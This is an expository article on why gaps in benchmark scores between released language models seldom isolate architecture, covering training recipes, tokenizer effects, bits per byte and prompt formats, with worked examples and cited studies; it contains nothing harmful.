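# Confounds in benchmark comparisons of publicly released language models

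## What a benchmark score depends on besides the architecture

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare language models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and readers compare them with other models' scores. Two released models hardly ever differ only in architecture, meaning the layers of a model and how they compute and connect. Their developers usually trained them on different text, with different amounts of computing, and gave them different further training before release. Whoever ran the benchmark may also have presented the questions differently. Each of these differences can change a score, but many people treat a gap between scores as evidence about architecture.

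### How a language model is made

A fixed procedure called the tokenizer splits text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Given a sequence of tokens, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It generates text by picking one, adding it to the sequence and repeating the process. The model's architecture is the design of the computation that turns the input into these probabilities. Most current models are transformers, whose attention layers let each token draw directly on the tokens before it. Some other architectures use recurrent or linear-attention layers, which carry forward a fixed-size memory, and hybrid models combine these with attention layers.

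An architecture does nothing useful until training sets the values of its parameters, typically billions of numbers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The longest stage is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token of a huge body of text (up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3). An optimiser, or update rule, turns prediction errors into small changes to the parameters that gradually improve the predictions. In mid-training, the team then trained the model on 100 billion tokens selected for mathematics, code and question answering. They included instructions and written-out reasoning in this data to prepare the model for later training. Next, they trained it to handle long inputs, using another 50 or 100 billion tokens depending on model size. The result is a base model,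 which continues text but has not yet had its main training in following instructions.

Post-training turns the base model into something most people can use. For Olmo 3, it consisted of fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results such as a correct solution to a maths problem. The team made two models from the same base, one that reasons at length before answering and one that answers directly.

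A model's "training recipe" is everything that produces it apart from its architecture, including the tokenizer, data, optimiser, post-training and amount of compute. Researchers measure training compute in arithmetic operations (FLOPs). For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

### How a benchmark turns outputs into a score

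An evaluation harness is the software that builds the prompts, runs the model, extracts the answers and computes the score. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe how a widely used one, their own lm-eval, gets measurements out of a model. For multiple-choice questions it can work with probabilities alone. Suppose the question is x and one possible answer, y, consists of the tokens y₁ to yₘ. The model's log-probability for that answer is a sum over its tokens:

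log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

For each option, the harness sums the log-probabilities the model assigns to the option's tokens, and it marks the question correct if the right option has the highest sum. The model doesn't have to write anything, so the method suits base models. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so longer answers tend to score lower. Evaluators often compensate by dividing the sum by the answer's length, and must choose whether to measure that length in tokens or bytes.

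The harness can also measure how well a model predicts a whole text, which gives a prediction loss instead of an accuracy. Or it can let the model write freely and then search the output for an answer, usually by pattern matching. A model that solves the problem but states the answer in an unexpected form may then get no credit.

For coding tasks, the evaluator typically runs the model's program against a set of tests. For open-ended tasks, a second language model often grades the answers, and the choice of grader can change which model ranks first. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) gives an example from AgentRewardBench, a benchmark for AI agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first under human experts' labels, but GPT-4o ranked first under labels from GPT-4o-mini.

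Even on a simple benchmark, evaluators make different choices. The research group Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Each worded its prompt differently, and their default temperatures (which control how randomly the model picks its tokens) ranged from 0 to 1. Open models' scores also depended on which company hosted them. Some hosts cut answers off early, and others returned errors, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers.

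### What a confound is

In a comparison of two models, a confound is a factor other than the one being studied that differs between them and affects the score. In an invented example, model A scores 60 on a benchmark and model B scores 66. Both have 7 billion parameters, but A is a transformer and B is a hybrid, and B's developer attributes the gap to the hybrid design. But B also has a different tokenizer, and its training data contains more mathematics. B was trained on 6 trillion tokens and A on 2 trillion, which took about 2.5 × 10²³ and 8.4 × 10²² operations respectively. B's post-training also included reinforcement learning, while A's did not.

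That makes five differences and one gap of six points. Assume for now that each difference adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. The five numbers then have to sum to six, and no other constraint applies. Here are four of the infinitely many ways to do it:

| Difference between A and B | All architecture | No architecture effect | Architecture hurts | Architecture helps by more than the gap |
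| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | +6 | 0 | −3 | +10 |
| Tokenizer | 0 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Training data | 0 | +2 | +5 | 0 |
| Training compute | 0 | +2 | +3 | 0 |
| Post-training | 0 | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Total | +6 | +6 | +6 | +6 |

The two scores fit every column equally well. Some columns may seem more plausible than others, for instance because three times the compute usually helps, but we know that from other experiments. Running more benchmarks on the same two models does not solve the problem either. Extra mathematics in the training data may add ten points on one test and none on another, so each new benchmark adds one equation and five unknowns.

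The gap between two models' scores is also uncertain. On a benchmark with 198 questions, the standard error of the difference between a score of 60 and a score of 66 is nearly 5 points, if one treats the two results as independent, so there may be no real difference to divide between the architecture and other causes.

Published models "differ on nearly every axis at once", according to Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, a project that trains openly documented reference models. Comparing models within one family only partly avoids this problem. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of tokenizers, points out that models in the same family may differ in training duration, and that the smaller Qwen 3 models learned partly from larger ones.

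Language models differ in more than architecture, just as patients in an epidemiological study differ in age, diet and income. *Principles of confounder selection* (VanderWeele, 2019) proposes a practical rule for such studies, which is to control for every factor that causes the exposure, the outcome or both, except instrumental variables. In a benchmark comparison, the exposure is the architecture and the outcome is the score. The rule is hard to follow for language models because developers often do not disclose the make-up of their training data, and researchers cannot control for a factor they have no information about.

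An architecture can also affect a score indirectly, by changing how the model is trained. Suppose hybrid layers run faster, and the developer of a hybrid model used the saved compute to train on more tokens. The extra tokens are then partly an effect of the architecture. Whether to hold the token count fixed depends on whether the comparison should include that indirect effect.

### Three questions about one score table

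People use the same table of scores to answer at least three questions:

- Which released model performs better as shipped?
- Which training recipe gets more from a given compute budget?
- Which architecture is better with all else equal?

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, draw a similar distinction for AI agents and compare it to motor racing. A test bench measures the engine, while a lap time also depends on the car, the driver, the tyres and the strategy. Both measurements are valid, but they support different claims. They advise evaluators to declare first what belongs to the thing being compared. Any other difference is a confound, unless the evaluator varies it on purpose.

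Someone choosing a model to use cares about the model as shipped, including all five differences between A and B, so B's lead counts in full whatever its cause. The two models still need comparable test conditions, and the test needs enough questions. Huang compared the ten highest entries on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and found a dependable winner in only 5 of the 45 possible pairs, using 95 percent intervals and a minimum lead of 2 points.

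A developer planning a training run wants the recipe that makes the most of the budget. To compare recipes, the models being compared must have been trained with equal compute, or the comparison must adjust for the difference, since a model trained with three times as much compute may score higher for that reason. The models should also have the same architecture, because otherwise the effect of the recipe can't be separated from that of the architecture.

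The developer also has to decide what "the most" means. In the pretraining runs of *ArchSpace* (2026), the recipe with the lowest prediction loss did not have the highest benchmark score, though all the losses were within 1 percent of the lowest. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained Google's early language model BERT 25 times with the same recipe, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data, and the scores still varied. A single released model is therefore only one sample of what its recipe can produce.

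A researcher deciding which layers to build into the next model needs the comparison with all else equal, which is by far the most demanding of the three. For such a comparison in *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained all models of the same size on the same data in the same order, with the same tokenizer. Allen-Zhu also tuned the learning rate for every model, including the baselines, and benchmarked base models so that post-training could not affect the scores. One run at 8 billion parameters cost roughly $100,000.

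The same factor can therefore confound one comparison and be part of what another is meant to measure. If B's tokenizer needs fewer tokens than A's for the same text, B can fit more text into its context length, the longest input it can take. Users get that benefit, so a comparison of shipped models should include it. It is also one of the things a developer tests when comparing recipes. The researcher has to remove it, because a transformer could use the same tokenizer. lm-eval treats a model and its tokenizer as one system, which is right for users but hides a confound from the researcher.

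### What an evaluator can change after release

For each factor, the table below lists the questions whose answers include it, and what an outside evaluator can do about it once the model is released.

| Factor | Part of the answer for | Can an evaluator change it after release? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokenizer | shipped model, recipe | Only by retraining |
| Training data | shipped model, recipe | Only by retraining; further training can add data but not remove it |
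| Training compute | shipped model | Only by retraining, unless the developer released earlier checkpoints |
| Optimiser and its settings | shipped model, recipe | Only by retraining |
| Context length | shipped model, recipe | Shorter inputs are easy; a longer trained length takes more training |
| Post-training | shipped model, recipe | Yes, if the developer released the base model; otherwise only by retraining |
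| Prompt and scoring | usually none | Yes |

The prompt and the scoring method are the only factors that evaluators largely control, and even these depend on how much access they have to the model. Biderman and colleagues note that many commercial services do not return the log-probabilities needed for likelihood scoring. Evaluators using those services have to rely on written answers.

Whether outsiders can control for several other factors depends largely on what the developer published. The Olmo team released its intermediate checkpoints and base models, so outsiders can compare models at an earlier stage of training or before post-training. Qwen 3 32B, a close competitor, has no released base model, so nobody outside the company can compare it with other models before post-training. When only retraining would remove a difference, an evaluator can either try to estimate its effect statistically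 from many released models or train new models that match in everything else.

### When factors interact

The arithmetic for models A and B assumed that each difference is worth a fixed number of points. Often it isn't, because the best choice for one factor depends on another. Statisticians call this an interaction. Reduce the invented example to two differences, architecture and optimiser, and suppose someone could fill in all four combinations:

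| | Old optimiser | New optimiser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 60 (model A) | 61 |
| Hybrid | 58 | 66 (model B) |

If we start from A and change the optimiser first, the new optimiser adds 1 point and the hybrid layers then add 5. If we change the architecture first, the hybrid layers lower the score by 2 points and the new optimiser then adds 8. Both calculations are correct, so the architecture doesn't account for a fixed share of the six-point difference. Giving both models the same optimiser doesn't settle which architecture is better either, because the old optimiser favours the transformer and the new one favours the hybrid. It is fairer to compare each architecture at its best settings, here 61 for the transformer and 66 for the hybrid, which requires tuning the baseline as carefully as the new design.

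*Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) reports such an interaction in a small GPT-2 model, where going from 12 attention heads to 6 changed which optimiser suited the model best, though this was measured by how its internal representations scale, not by a benchmark score. Parts of an architecture can also interact with each other. Allen-Zhu compared two linear-attention designs and found that the more elaborate one led at every model size. Adding a small layer that mixes each token with the three before it nearly eliminated that lead.

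A benchmark score also depends on the prompt. Biderman and colleagues tried two common prompt styles on several older models and found that the better style varied from model to model. Giving every model the same prompt may therefore still favour some of them.

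## Comparing models that use different tokenizers

Comparing models with different tokenizers raises two problems. The first is that some measurements aren't directly comparable, because perplexity, output length and context length all depend on token counts, and a token holds more text in some models than in others. Simple arithmetic mostly corrects this. The second is that the tokenizer affects what a model learns and which tasks it does well, and no adjustment to the scores can remove that effect.

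### From perplexity to bits per byte

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−[ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] / n)

The sum in square brackets, with its sign reversed, is the model's total loss on the text. Dividing by n gives the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely ones.

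Perplexity depends on the tokenizer because the loss is averaged over tokens. If a tokenizer cuts text into shorter tokens, the model makes more predictions, but they are easier on average, so its average loss is lower. Two models can therefore predict the same text equally well and still have different perplexities.

The total loss doesn't have this problem. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives a probability for the whole text, wherever the cuts fall. Bits per byte starts from the total loss and divides it by a number that is the same for every model:

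1. The total loss is n × ln(perplexity), in units based on the natural logarithm.
2. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits, which gives n × log₂(perplexity).
3. Dividing by N, the number of bytes in the text, gives the loss per byte.

bits per byte = n × log₂(perplexity) / N = log₂(perplexity) / (average bytes per token)

A byte is a unit of computer storage. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three.

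In an invented example, one model has a perplexity of 8 and its tokens average 4.5 bytes. Since log₂ 8 is 3, its loss is 3 / 4.5 = 0.667 bits per byte. Another model has a perplexity of 10, but its tokens average 5.2 bytes, so its loss is 3.32 / 5.2 = 0.639 bits per byte. The second model predicts the text better despite its higher perplexity. On a text of one million bytes, its total loss is about 28,000 bits lower.

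Taylor and McCoy take a slightly different route in their Weighted Perplexity Benchmark, which they describe in a blog post. They keep perplexity as the unit but convert every model's result to the token count of one reference tokenizer, that of Llama 3. If a model's own tokenizer produces n tokens for the text and the reference tokenizer produces r, then:

normalised perplexity = perplexity^(n / r)

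This averages the model's total loss over r tokens instead of n. On any one text, it ranks models exactly as bits per byte does, because both methods divide the total loss by a number that is the same for every model.

Taylor and McCoy applied the method to 18 models on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Llama 3's tokenizer cut the text into 288,768 tokens, Qwen's into 3.5 percent more and Mixtral's into 13.8 percent more. Because the token ratio is an exponent, the effect on perplexity is larger than the difference in token counts. Mixtral 8x7B's perplexity rose from 4.10 to 4.99, or by 22 percent. Here are two pairs of models whose order changed:

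| Model | Raw perplexity | Normalised perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 6.26 | 6.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.10 | 4.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.74 | 4.90 |

Only four of the 153 pairs among the 18 models changed order, and in each case the two models were neighbours in the raw ranking. So for English text and mainstream tokenizers, raw perplexity usually ranks two models correctly when the gap between them is large, but is unreliable when the gap is small.

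Both methods involve a small approximation. A text can usually be split into tokens in more than one way, and the calculation uses only the probability of the split the tokenizer produces. Cao and Rimell (2021) proposed adding up the probabilities of all possible splits, but Taylor and McCoy point out that this takes much more computation.

How bits per byte is calculated can also matter. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, recommend counting the bytes of the original text rather than those of the tokenizer's decoded output, because some tokenizers alter characters, which changes the byte count. They also recommend formatting the text as in training, for instance with the same start-of-text marker. A faulty tokenizer can make a model's score look better than it should. One of their tokenizers lacked 32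 of the 128 byte values they checked, so it could not fully encode some texts. When they rebuilt it without the defect and trained a new model, the average over 31 languages worsened by 0.009 bits per byte, more than seven times the standard deviation between training runs that differ only in their random seed.

Readers should check how a publication defines bits per byte. *TokSuite* describes its bits-per-byte curves as the loss divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. That quantity differs from standard bits per byte because it does not account for how much text each token covers.

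### What bits per byte leaves out

Bits per byte puts models on the same scale for a given text, but it doesn't make different languages comparable. Meister and colleagues used a set of sentences translated into many languages, in which the average sentence took 124 bytes in Chinese, 159 in German and 356 in Bengali. A model that needed 100 bits per sentence in each language would score 0.81, 0.63 and 0.28 bits per byte, and would appear far better at Bengali than at Chinese. Meister and colleagues recommend also reporting bits per sentence when parallel translations are available.

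The choice of evaluation text can decide which model looks better. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained models that differed only in their tokenizer and measured their bits per byte on several collections of text. One tokenizer had learned its vocabulary mostly from English and five other widely used languages. Its model had one of the best results on held-out text from the training mixture, which was mainly English. It did worse than a model whose tokenizer had broader language coverage when all 31 training languages counted equally. But it beat that model by 0.023 bits per byte on a set of 215 languages, most of which neither model had trained on.

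Meister attributes that last result to tokenization rather than to better multilingual modelling. The narrow tokenizer splits text in an unfamiliar language into tiny fragments, and the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. A broader vocabulary produces longer tokens that resemble words in languages the model knows, which leads to confident wrong predictions, and these raise the loss more than hedged ones do. Evaluators comparing how well two models handle a language should first check that both were trained on it.

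Bits per byte also depends on how much earlier text the model can use. If both models can take in 2,048 tokens, the one with longer tokens can use more text for each prediction. Meister and colleagues avoided this by scoring sentences short enough to fit within the limit under every tokenizer.

Bits per byte corrects only the unit of measurement. If one model predicts text better than another after the correction, its tokenizer may still be the reason.

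### Token limits on input and output

Many evaluations cap the length of the input or the answer, usually in tokens. The same cap allows different amounts of text under different tokenizers, so a model with shorter tokens may reach the cap before it gives its answer. Comparisons of how concisely models reason have the same problem when they measure length in tokens.

In *OckBench*, Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared models by accuracy and output length in tokens on mathematics, coding and science problems. To check whether tokenizers distorted the result, they ran several mainstream tokenizers over all of one reference model's output. The token counts differed by at most 10 percent. Some models with similar accuracy differed in output length by a factor of 26, so tokenizers explain very little of that gap. They could, however, account for a difference of 5 or 10 percent.

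The 10 percent figure is based on text that one model produced on those problems, and the difference can be larger for other kinds of text. *TokSuite* reports that the tokenizers of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 used almost the same number of tokens per English word, 1.26 and 1.28, but 1.94 and 2.45 per Farsi word. A token cap that allows both models about the same amount of English text therefore allows Qwen 3 about a fifth less text in Farsi. Evaluators can set caps in characters or bytes instead, or set them high enough that no model reaches them.

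### How a tokenizer affects ability

A model receives each token as an ID number and learns from the training text what the token stands for, so the way the tokenizer cuts a text affects which patterns are easy to learn. Lesci and colleagues (2025), cited by Meister, found that giving a string its own token instead of splitting it in two can raise the probability a model assigns to it by up to 17 times.

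Tokenizers differ in how they split numbers, which can affect arithmetic scores. Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits from the left, while Qwen 3's treats every digit as a separate token. Under left-aligned grouping, 1337 becomes "133" and "7", and 13370 becomes "133" and "70", so the token "133" stands for 133 tens in one number and 133 hundreds in the other. Grouping from the right, as people do when they write 1,337, keeps each group's place value fixed. According to Meister's summary, Singh and Strouse (2024) found that changing only how digits were split changed accuracy on arithmetic tasks by about 20 percent. They tested models that are now several generations old, so the size of the effect may be different in current models.

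Spelling is the best-known case, because many models failed to count the r's in "strawberry" and many people blamed the tokenizer. Uzan and Pinter (2026) tested this in *CharBench* with questions about 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters. They had seven models, all from the GPT-4o era or earlier, count how often a character appears in a string or find where it first or last appears. The models had to answer with only a number, so they couldn't spell the string out first. On average they were right 77 percent of the time when counting a character, but only 32 percent when locating its last occurrence.

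Uzan and Pinter then checked which properties of a word were associated with errors. The number of tokens in the word hardly mattered, with an average correlation of −0.05 for counting a character and 0.00 for finding its first occurrence. The number of times the character appeared was a much better predictor for counting. The length of the token containing the character mattered for locating it. Token length had a correlation with accuracy of −0.23 for first occurrences and −0.15 for last ones, and about −0.25 on both for GPT-4o, the best model. This fits the idea that models have more trouble telling where letters are in a long token. The popular explanation is therefore better supported for locating letters than for counting them. The evidence is only correlational, though, because they compared different words within each model and did not retrain any model with another tokenizer.

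Tokenizers can lack good tokens for some symbols or scripts. The tokenizer of T5, an older Google model, can't represent curly braces, which makes the model a poor choice for many programming languages. More often, a tokenizer that learned its vocabulary from little text in some script has to build that script's characters and words from small fragments. The model then needs more tokens to read or write the same sentence, and it sees less text in that language if its training budget is set in tokens.

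Errors in the input cause a related difficulty, because a typing mistake can change how the tokenizer splits the whole word. *TokSuite* gives the example of the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (number of days). With the space in the wrong place, Llama 3.2's tokenizer produces "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", which no longer line up with the two words. The output of a byte-level tokenizer, such as ByT5's, changes only where the mistake is.

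### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizer

To measure the effects of tokenizers, *TokSuite* trained 14 models with 14 existing tokenizers and kept everything else the same. Each model used the architecture of Llama 3.2 1B, with about one billion parameters outside the layers that depend on vocabulary size. Each trained for 100,000 steps on about 100 billion tokens, 40 percent of them English and 15 percent each Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The models started from the same random values, including the values for any token that two tokenizers shared.

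The team then wrote a test of about 5,000 questions. They began with simple items, such as completing "The capital of France is", which most of the 14 models answered correctly. Native speakers translated 40 of these into the other four languages and altered them in ways that change the tokens but not the meaning. They introduced typing errors, left out accents, used the wrong keyboard and replaced letters with decorative Unicode versions. Smaller sets covered arithmetic and scientific notation. The measure is the relative drop in accuracy:

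drop = (accuracy on plain questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on plain questions

A model that scores 90 percent on the plain questions and 72 percent on the altered ones has a relative drop of 0.20. The table lists each tokenizer's average drop, its vocabulary size, and the amount of text its model was trained on.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | Training text (GB) | Average drop |
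| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 216 | 0.17 |
| ByT5 | 259 | 100 | 0.22 |
| Comma | 64,000 | 279 | 0.22 |
| BLOOM | 250,680 | 438 | 0.22 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 477 | 0.22 |
| mBERT | 110,000 | 446 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 467 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 264 | 0.25 |
| Phi-3 | 32,064 | 287 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3 | 151,646 | 411 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 452 | 0.26 |
| Aya | 255,029 | 468 | 0.26 |
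| Gemma 2 | 256,128 | 471 | 0.26 |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 437 | 0.27 |

TokenMonster's win is surprising because it has a small vocabulary learned only from English. The team suspects that its consistency helps. For example, unlike many tokenizers, it doesn't have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it. But its model did worse on the plain questions, answering 88 percent correctly in English, compared with 98 percent for the model using Gemma 2's tokenizer.

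Most of the other differences are too small to take seriously. Training the Llama 3.2 version from three different random starting points gave average drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. Nine of the 14 tokenizers fall within that range. Four more are just below it at 0.22, including XGLM's, which is that low because of a single category. XGLM's tokenizer converts decorative Unicode letters into ordinary ones before the model receives them, so its drop in that category was 0.11, compared with an average of 0.53 for all tokenizers. Without that category, XGLM and Llama 3.2 both have an average drop of 0.23.

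Larger models lost only slightly less accuracy. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the average drop was 0.26 at 300 million parameters, 0.26 at one billion and 0.22 at seven billion, while accuracy on the plain questions rose from 78 to 93 percent. The team concludes that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than model size. The gap between TokenMonster and the other tokenizers supports this conclusion, but for most pairs of tokenizers, the difference is no larger than the improvement from one to seven billion parameters.

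### Equal tokens or equal text

Models whose tokens differ in average length can't be trained on both the same number of tokens and the same amount of text, so an experimenter who wants to vary only the tokenizer has to choose which to hold constant. *TokSuite* held the number of tokens constant, so models with longer tokens were trained on more text. 100 billion tokens came to about 100 GB of text for ByT5, whose tokens are single bytes, and 471 GB for Gemma 2. If every model is instead given the same text, those with shorter tokens take more training steps and use more compute.

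Whether to train the models on equal tokens or equal text depends on the question. With equal tokens, the models take the same number of steps and use roughly the same compute, so the result includes the advantage of fitting more text into each token. That suits a developer with a fixed compute budget, who would get this advantage in practice. Equal text suits someone who has a fixed amount of data and wants to know which tokenizer helps a model learn most from it. *TokSuite* uses equal tokens, on the grounds that training duration strongly affects performance and that equal text would leave some models undertrained or overtrained by comparison.

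They checked the choice by training four more models on the text that the Llama 3.2 version had read:

| Tokenizer | Tokens for the same text (billions) | Drop with equal tokens | Drop with equal text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 | 100 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 | 105 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 3 | 115 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Comma | 170 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Training Comma's model on far more tokens raised its accuracy on plain questions from 84 to 86 percent but did not make it more robust. The team takes this as evidence that the amount of training text does not explain the differences in robustness. However, Comma also lost its lead over the other three models, and all four results now lie within 0.02 of each other, which is less than the spread between random starting points. The control also left out the TokenMonster and ByT5 models, which were trained on the least text and would have been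 the most informative to check.

Other experiments suggest that the choice between equal tokens and equal text occasionally matters. Meister and colleagues compared 25 pairs of tokenizers that differed in a single design decision, training each model on the same number of tokens. When they retrained selected pairs on equal amounts of text, one of the 25 results reversed. They also re-examined the common belief that tokenizers that compress text into fewer tokens produce better models. They adjusted for the amount of text each model was trained on in four different ways, and the relationship was statistically significant in only one. Compression may have looked useful in earlier studies partly because models whose tokenizers compressed more were trained on more text.

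### How the effect varies by language and task

On English benchmarks, tokenizers seem to make little difference. In *Beyond Text Compression*, Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters on the same English text, using six tokenizers at each size. The larger models' average scores across four reasoning benchmarks ranged only from 54.7 to 56.3 percent. Aya 23's tokenizer came first among the small models but Falcon's came first among the large ones, which suggests that much of the difference is noise.

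Translation gave a very different result. Lotz and colleagues fine-tuned the models to translate between English and Czech, German, Russian or Chinese, and the tokenizers ranked in much the same order at both model sizes. A 350-million-parameter model with Aya 23's multilingual tokenizer had an average error score of 8.7 (lower is better), while the 2.7-billion-parameter model with GPT-2's tokenizer scored 9.6. The models had trained almost entirely on English before the fine-tuning, so these results may overstate how much the tokenizer matters for a model trained on plenty of Russian or Chinese.

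Meister and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on languages, published in October 2026 and covering 123 models and 54 tokenizers, measured separately in 31 languages. Their main models had 1.27 billion parameters and vocabularies of around 128,000 tokens, and were trained on about 9.2 billion tokens. In every language, changing the tokenizer affected bits per byte more than changing the random seed did. No tokenizer was best in every language, and 16 of the 54 came first in at least one.

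The languages with the least training data were generally the most sensitive. Across the 31 languages, the correlation between a language's share of the model's training data and the spread of its results was −0.52. Chinese was an exception, with a large share and the largest spread in bits per byte, though Bengali and Tamil had larger spreads in bits per sentence. Leaving any of the 31 languages out of the tokenizer's training text made the model worse at that language, by 0.264 bits per byte for Chinese and 0.088 for Korean. Sharing the vocabulary with other languages hardly worsened the English result. Extending the tokenizer's training text from six languages to all 31 changed it by less than a new random seed would.

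A bigger share of the vocabulary doesn't always help a small language. Meister and colleagues tested this by reversing the shares, so that the languages with the least text in the model's training data had the most in the tokenizer's. Tamil received the largest share, and the model's performance on it worsened by 0.267 bits per byte, more than on any other language. The team suspects that the model had too little Tamil text to learn what all the new tokens meant. When they repeated the experiment without reusing any training documents, performance on Tamil still worsened, but by about half as much. The best tokenizer for a language depends partly on the model's training data, so an evaluator can't fully separate the effects of the two.

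Differences on particular tasks are harder to establish. For *TokEval*, Meister trained models with 46 tokenizer configurations and looked for tokenizer properties that predict performance. The best predictor of bits per byte was how evenly the tokenizer uses its vocabulary, with a correlation of −0.80 on the languages the models had trained on. This property did not predict scores on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. The only one of the 14 properties that did was how well token boundaries match the units of program code, and Meister attributes that correlation to how the tokenizers handle line breaks.

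To see how precise these results were, Meister retrained some configurations with different random seeds. The best and twentieth-best tokenizers differed by 0.0069 bits per byte, about six times the standard deviation between seeds, so that gap is probably real, but most gaps between neighbours in the ranking are not. On the programming problems, every gap between neighbours was smaller than the variation between seeds. An evaluator who sees a small gap in coding scores between two released models therefore has little basis for attributing it to their tokenizers.

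### What an evaluator can do

An evaluator who can't retrain the models can still check whether the tokenizer is a plausible cause of a gap in scores. The quickest way is to run both tokenizers over the benchmark's questions and answers, which takes seconds and doesn't require the models. If the two split the text in nearly the same way, including the numbers and symbols, the tokenizer is unlikely to make the questions themselves harder for one model, though it could still have affected training.

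If two tokenizers split the same text differently, their measured properties give a hint about which one helps its model more. Meister and colleagues combined nine such properties, measured separately for each language, and correctly predicted which of two tokenizers would give the lower average bits per byte in 89 percent of held-out pairs. But they had built most of the tokenizers themselves, with similar vocabulary sizes. In *TokEval*, a similar method predicted that Llama 3's tokenizer would rank first out of 40 in bits per byte on held-out training text, but it ranked 21st.

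Splitting the benchmark by type of question also helps. If a model's lead comes mostly from arithmetic, spelling or a language with little training data, the tokenizer may well be the cause. A lead of similar size on ordinary English questions probably has another cause. In the experiment by Lotz and colleagues, changing the tokenizer shifted the average of four English benchmarks by less than 2 points, so a tokenizer alone would be unlikely to explain the six-point gap between models A and B in the earlier example.

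Evaluators can also test for sensitivity directly, by altering the questions in ways that change the tokens but not the meaning. The *TokSuite* questions are available in lm-eval for this purpose. A difference between two models' results doesn't prove that their tokenizers caused it. On these questions, the released base model Qwen 3 8B had an average drop of 0.11 and Llama 3.1 8B had one of 0.19, but the matched models with the same two tokenizers both had a drop of 0.26. The released models' advantage over the matched ones, and Qwen's advantage over Llama, must come largely from something other than the tokenizer, such as their much longer training.

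One way to work around a tokenizer without retraining is to convert a model's token probabilities into probabilities for individual bytes. *TokSuite* tested this on its model with Gemma 2's tokenizer. The average drop shrank from 0.26 to 0.17, level with TokenMonster. But accuracy on the plain questions fell from 86 to 65 percent, and scoring 40 examples took several hours instead of a few minutes.

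## Choosing the prompt format and the scoring rule

Evaluators can't change a released model's tokenizer, but they choose how to ask the questions and how to score the answers. These choices can move a score by a few points, and occasionally by tens of points. They also affect some models more than others, so they can change which of two models scores higher.

### One question through the harness

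Suppose a science benchmark includes the question "Which instrument measures wind speed?" with four possible answers: ruler, thermometer, anemometer and graduated cylinder. The evaluator first decides whether to include these options in the prompt. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists them with letters and the model must pick a letter. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the harness measures how likely the model is to continue with each answer.

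The multiple-choice format resembles an ordinary exam, but it requires the model to match each letter to its option, which weaker base models can't do. According to *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating base models, OpenAI got much better results from GPT-3 in 2020 with the cloze format. The cloze format can't properly handle an option like "none of the above", because the model never sees the other options.

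Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models in both formats. Here are four of their results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions on which guessing scores about 25 percent:

| Model | Cloze | Multiple-choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon 7B | 49.7 | 27.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 54.2 | 52.6 |
| OLMo 7B 0424 | 51.2 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.0 | 93.7 |

Llama 2 7B beats OLMo 7B 0424 by 3 points in the cloze format and loses by 14 in the multiple-choice format. Falcon 7B seems to have almost no knowledge if we look only at its multiple-choice score. OLMo 7B 0424 scored no better than chance on multiple-choice questions until about 400 billion tokens into its training. Its cloze scores were already informative by then, so the cloze format is the safer choice for small experimental models with short training runs.

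The evaluator also decides how many worked examples to put before the question, which ones, and in what order. The examples show the model what kind of answer to give. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) compared models on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, with no examples and with two. They averaged each result over 16 combinations of instruction wording and option order. Llama 3.2 3B led Qwen2 1.5B by 3.8 points without examples, but Qwen2 1.5B led by 16.6 points with two.

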